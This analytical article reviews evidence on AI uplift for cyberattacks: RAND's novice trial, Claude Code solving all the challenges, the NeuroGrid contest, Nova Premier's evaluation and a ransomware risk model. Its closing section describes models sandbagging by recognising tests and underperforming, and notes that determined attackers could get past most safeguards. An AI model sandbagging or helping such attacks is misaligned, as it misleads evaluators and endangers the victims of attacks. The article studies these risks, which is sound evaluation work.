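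The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack. The AI groups used general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

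An 18-point gain for novices would matter a great deal, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real. If the two skill levels had equal numbers, each group had about 39 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is roughly 20 percentage points, so the true effect for novices could be anything from slightly negative to nearly 40 points. Detecting an 18-point effect reliably would take at least 100 people per group. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of two differences.

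Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their performance at every step. If so, such models may mainly increase the number of people who attempt attacks. A benchmark that runs a model on its own can't detect this effect because no novices take part.

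Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison also excludes everyone who failed. If AI helped slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate the true gain.

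Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals therefore seriously slowed about a fifth of the AI group. A specialised model might have avoided this delay, but the trial didn't include one, so it can't show how many more people would have finished.

### The same challenges in April 2026

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which tested Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, on the same challenges. It solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

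People in the trial had worked on the harder challenges with a chatbot for up to eight hours and almost always failed. The second test used newer models, but they also worked as agents, running commands, reading the results and trying again. A person following a chatbot's advice can misunderstand it or lose patience, so some of the improvement probably came from removing the person from most of the work.

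Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now do what technical participants could not do in the trial, provided they can install Claude Code. That inference is reasonable, but no novices took part in the second test. The researchers knew what a correct solution looked like, whereas a beginner might not notice a stalled process or might stop too early. Once, a model also built on another model's progress on the target, which saved time and money.

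Together, the two results show that these challenges are useless for comparing a specialised model with a general-purpose one. With the chatbots of 2025, almost everyone failed the harder chains, so a slightly better model would probably have made no visible difference. By April 2026, a general-purpose agent could solve all the challenges, so a specialised model could only have been faster.

### Other trials and contests

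Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Among the teams using AI, 73% solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Hack The Box, which organised the contest, calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind.

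The comparison was only loosely controlled, because teams chose whether to register as users of AI agents. Those already comfortable with agents may also have been better organised or more experienced, so the 27-point difference could overstate what the agents contributed. RAND's study is smaller but provides better evidence about cause, because it was a randomised trial.

Accounts of NeuroGrid also disagree about who benefited. Help Net Security reports the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that AI-assisted teams produced 1.4 times as much overall and up to 4.1 times as much at the elite level, with weaker results for less-skilled teams. The two accounts may use different measures. A team's final rank is also a poor indicator of its skill, because the AI helped determine the rank. The contest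 therefore doesn't show whether novices or experts gain more, a question RAND also left open.

In a biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with a language model completed a set of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. A later analysis estimated that the model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. As in the RAND trial, the models of 2025 seemed to help with parts of the work more than with finishing it. But laboratory work needs manual skill, so an AI agent can't take it over as easily as it took over RAND's challenges.

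Companies also have people test models before release, but these tests don't always measure uplift. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's own security teams tried to use the model to write malware and find zero-days, but it describes no group that attempted the same work without the model. Such a test can show whether skilled people get something dangerous out of a model, but not how much the model helped them.

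In the same evaluation, Amazon's Nova Premier answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did not solve a larger share of 40 hacking challenges. Someone who looked only at the knowledge test would have concluded that the new model was better at hacking.

### How the risk model works

A trial measures what people achieve on a few set tasks. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many attackers there are, how often they strike and how much damage a successful attack does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* combines these factors in models of nine attack scenarios, which range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's intelligence service stealing secrets. Ransomware and infrastructure sabotage each have separate scenarios for small and large targets.

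In each scenario, the expected loss in a year is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. The researchers divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success.

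Researchers first estimate each factor in the expected harm for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, company surveys and a specialist's judgement. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

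The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They made estimates, discussed them at a workshop and then revised them. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, because even that required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the researchers used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each with a different professional background written into its instructions.

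On the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the factors widens the gap, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

### Ransomware against small firms

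In the scenario with human estimates, a gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in their public-facing systems. It copies each company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The researchers estimated that there are 10 such gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They started from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks, then estimated what share were gangs of this size that attacked firms of this kind using these methods.

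Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, and multiplying the probabilities of completing each step of an attack gives a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. Across all gangs, that makes 128 successful attacks a year. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. If 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, ransoms add an average of $165,000 per success. The researchers round the total to $0.8 million per success, which gives a baseline loss of $102 million a year.

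The table compares some of the baseline figures with the simulated experts' most likely values. "AI of 2025" means a model that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The last column describes an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor | No help from AI | AI of 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
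| First break-in succeeds | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Gang's code runs on the victim's machines | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gang gains higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Gang spreads through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encryption disrupts the victim | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

With the AI of 2025, the simulated experts' most likely total loss is $103 million a year. This figure isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution that runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, while the baseline comes from multiplying single values together.

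Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way gives about $246 million, or 2.4 times the baseline. The researchers warn that this is not a sound way to combine several experts' views, so the figure is only a rough check. The chance of success contributes most to the increase, rising by a factor of about 1.6, while the number of gangs, their attempts and the loss per success each rise by a fifth or less.

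The baseline also shows that excelling at one skill may help an attacker only a little. If a model made the first break-in succeed every time, the chance of a complete attack would rise from 6.4% to 10.7%. Losses would grow by two thirds if the gangs made no more attempts than before. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark that tested only the first break-in, while a gang using it would still fail nearly nine times out of ten. According to the simulated experts, a well-separated network or good backups would often defeat even a much more skilled attacker.

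### Why some estimates fell

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI than without AI. It was lower in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. In the espionage scenario, all four main factors were lower.

Part of the reason was that the simulated experts expected the AI of 2025 to slow down or mislead a team that was already very skilled, and small losses on several factors multiply into a large one. The researchers also attribute the result partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This can lower an average even if the most likely value stays the same.

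When a simulated expert narrows the range of an estimate, the estimated risk can fall by more than half, even if the expert never suggested that the attackers had become less dangerous. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution whose average is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. An invented baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100 has an average of 23.5. If the expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average drops to 10.8.

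The fall for espionage is therefore poor evidence that AI makes spies less effective. Google's account of a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week suggests that at least some spies find it useful. The table also shows a slightly lower chance of running code on the victim's machines with the stronger AI than with the weaker one, which is odd because the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

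The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The risk model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two experts who disagree about how dangerous a new AI is can compare their estimates factor by factor, and may find that they agree about its skill but not about how many new gangs it would attract.

### No comparison with a specialised model yet

None of these trials or risk estimates compares a specialised model with the general-purpose model it came from, and apparently no other published one does. The paired benchmark scores for OpenAI's models allow this comparison, but they don't involve human attackers or estimated losses.

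RAND's trial has the most suitable design. Researchers could give one group a general-purpose model and another its specialised version, then compare how many people finish. A third group, using a version of the general-purpose model that refuses less often, would help separate the effect of greater skill from that of fewer refusals. However, if about half the participants succeeded, the trial would need around 1,000 people per group to detect a difference of 6 percentage points, the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra on ExploitGym. A smaller trial could still detect a large effect, such as one caused by refusals.

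The risk model comes closest to expressing the difference as harm, because it links benchmark results to losses. In principle, someone could enter the results of two related AI models and compare the estimated losses. The researchers have not done this, and the current risk model would miss much of the difference. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, so it leaves out refusals and vetting, the clearest differences between the two kinds of AI model. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, which they left out because determined attackers could get past most safeguards at the time.

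### Weaknesses the methods share

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. It might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look safer than it is. Evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether the model couldn't do the task or held back. The model might also treat an obvious puzzle as harmless and help with something it would refuse during a real attack.

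Little published evidence shows how much this affects hacking tests. The nearest example concerns Nova Premier's ability to do AI research. The evaluation group METR found no sign of hidden ability, but noted that Amazon's filters had been running in some of the tests. It recommended repeating some tests without safeguards to rule out sandbagging.

Filters also affected Nova Premier's results on hacking challenges. In one challenge, a filter stopped the model from producing the exploit after it had outlined a workable approach. Its unchanged success rate may therefore reflect its safeguards as well as its skill. AISI ran its simulated networks with safeguards off, while RAND's participants had to deal with refusals, so the results aren't directly comparable.

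The risk model, like the trials, uses a small sample. It relies on nine experts, who disagreed widely about quantities. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Replacing people with simulated experts doesn't solve the problem, because five versions of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. Drawing 100,000 random values from the experts' estimates doesn't solve it either, because this makes the calculation more precise without adding any knowledge about attackers.

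Most of the tests also lack defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations need people or systems that can detect and respond to an attack, even though such tests cost more and the result depends on how good the defenders are. Similarly, the risk model doesn't estimate how companies would react to better-equipped attackers. Leaving defenders out probably makes every model look more dangerous than it is. It could also distort a comparison between two models if one is better at avoiding detection, because the test doesn't measure that skill.

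Tight token limits make models look weaker than they are, as UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* confirms. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance kept rising with the computing power used for each attempt, with no plateau. Even without a new model, an estimate can therefore become too low if attackers spend more on computing power.

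New models make estimates become outdated even sooner. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones and Astra had solved Zero Energy. RAND's trial was out of date before its results appeared in May, because the agent that solved all the trial's challenges was already available in April.

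A comparison between two models from the same month should hold up better than an estimate of either model's total risk, because changes such as better defences or cheaper computing would often affect both. But the comparison would need tasks that both models solve only some of the time, and such tasks have been becoming too easy for general-purpose models within months.
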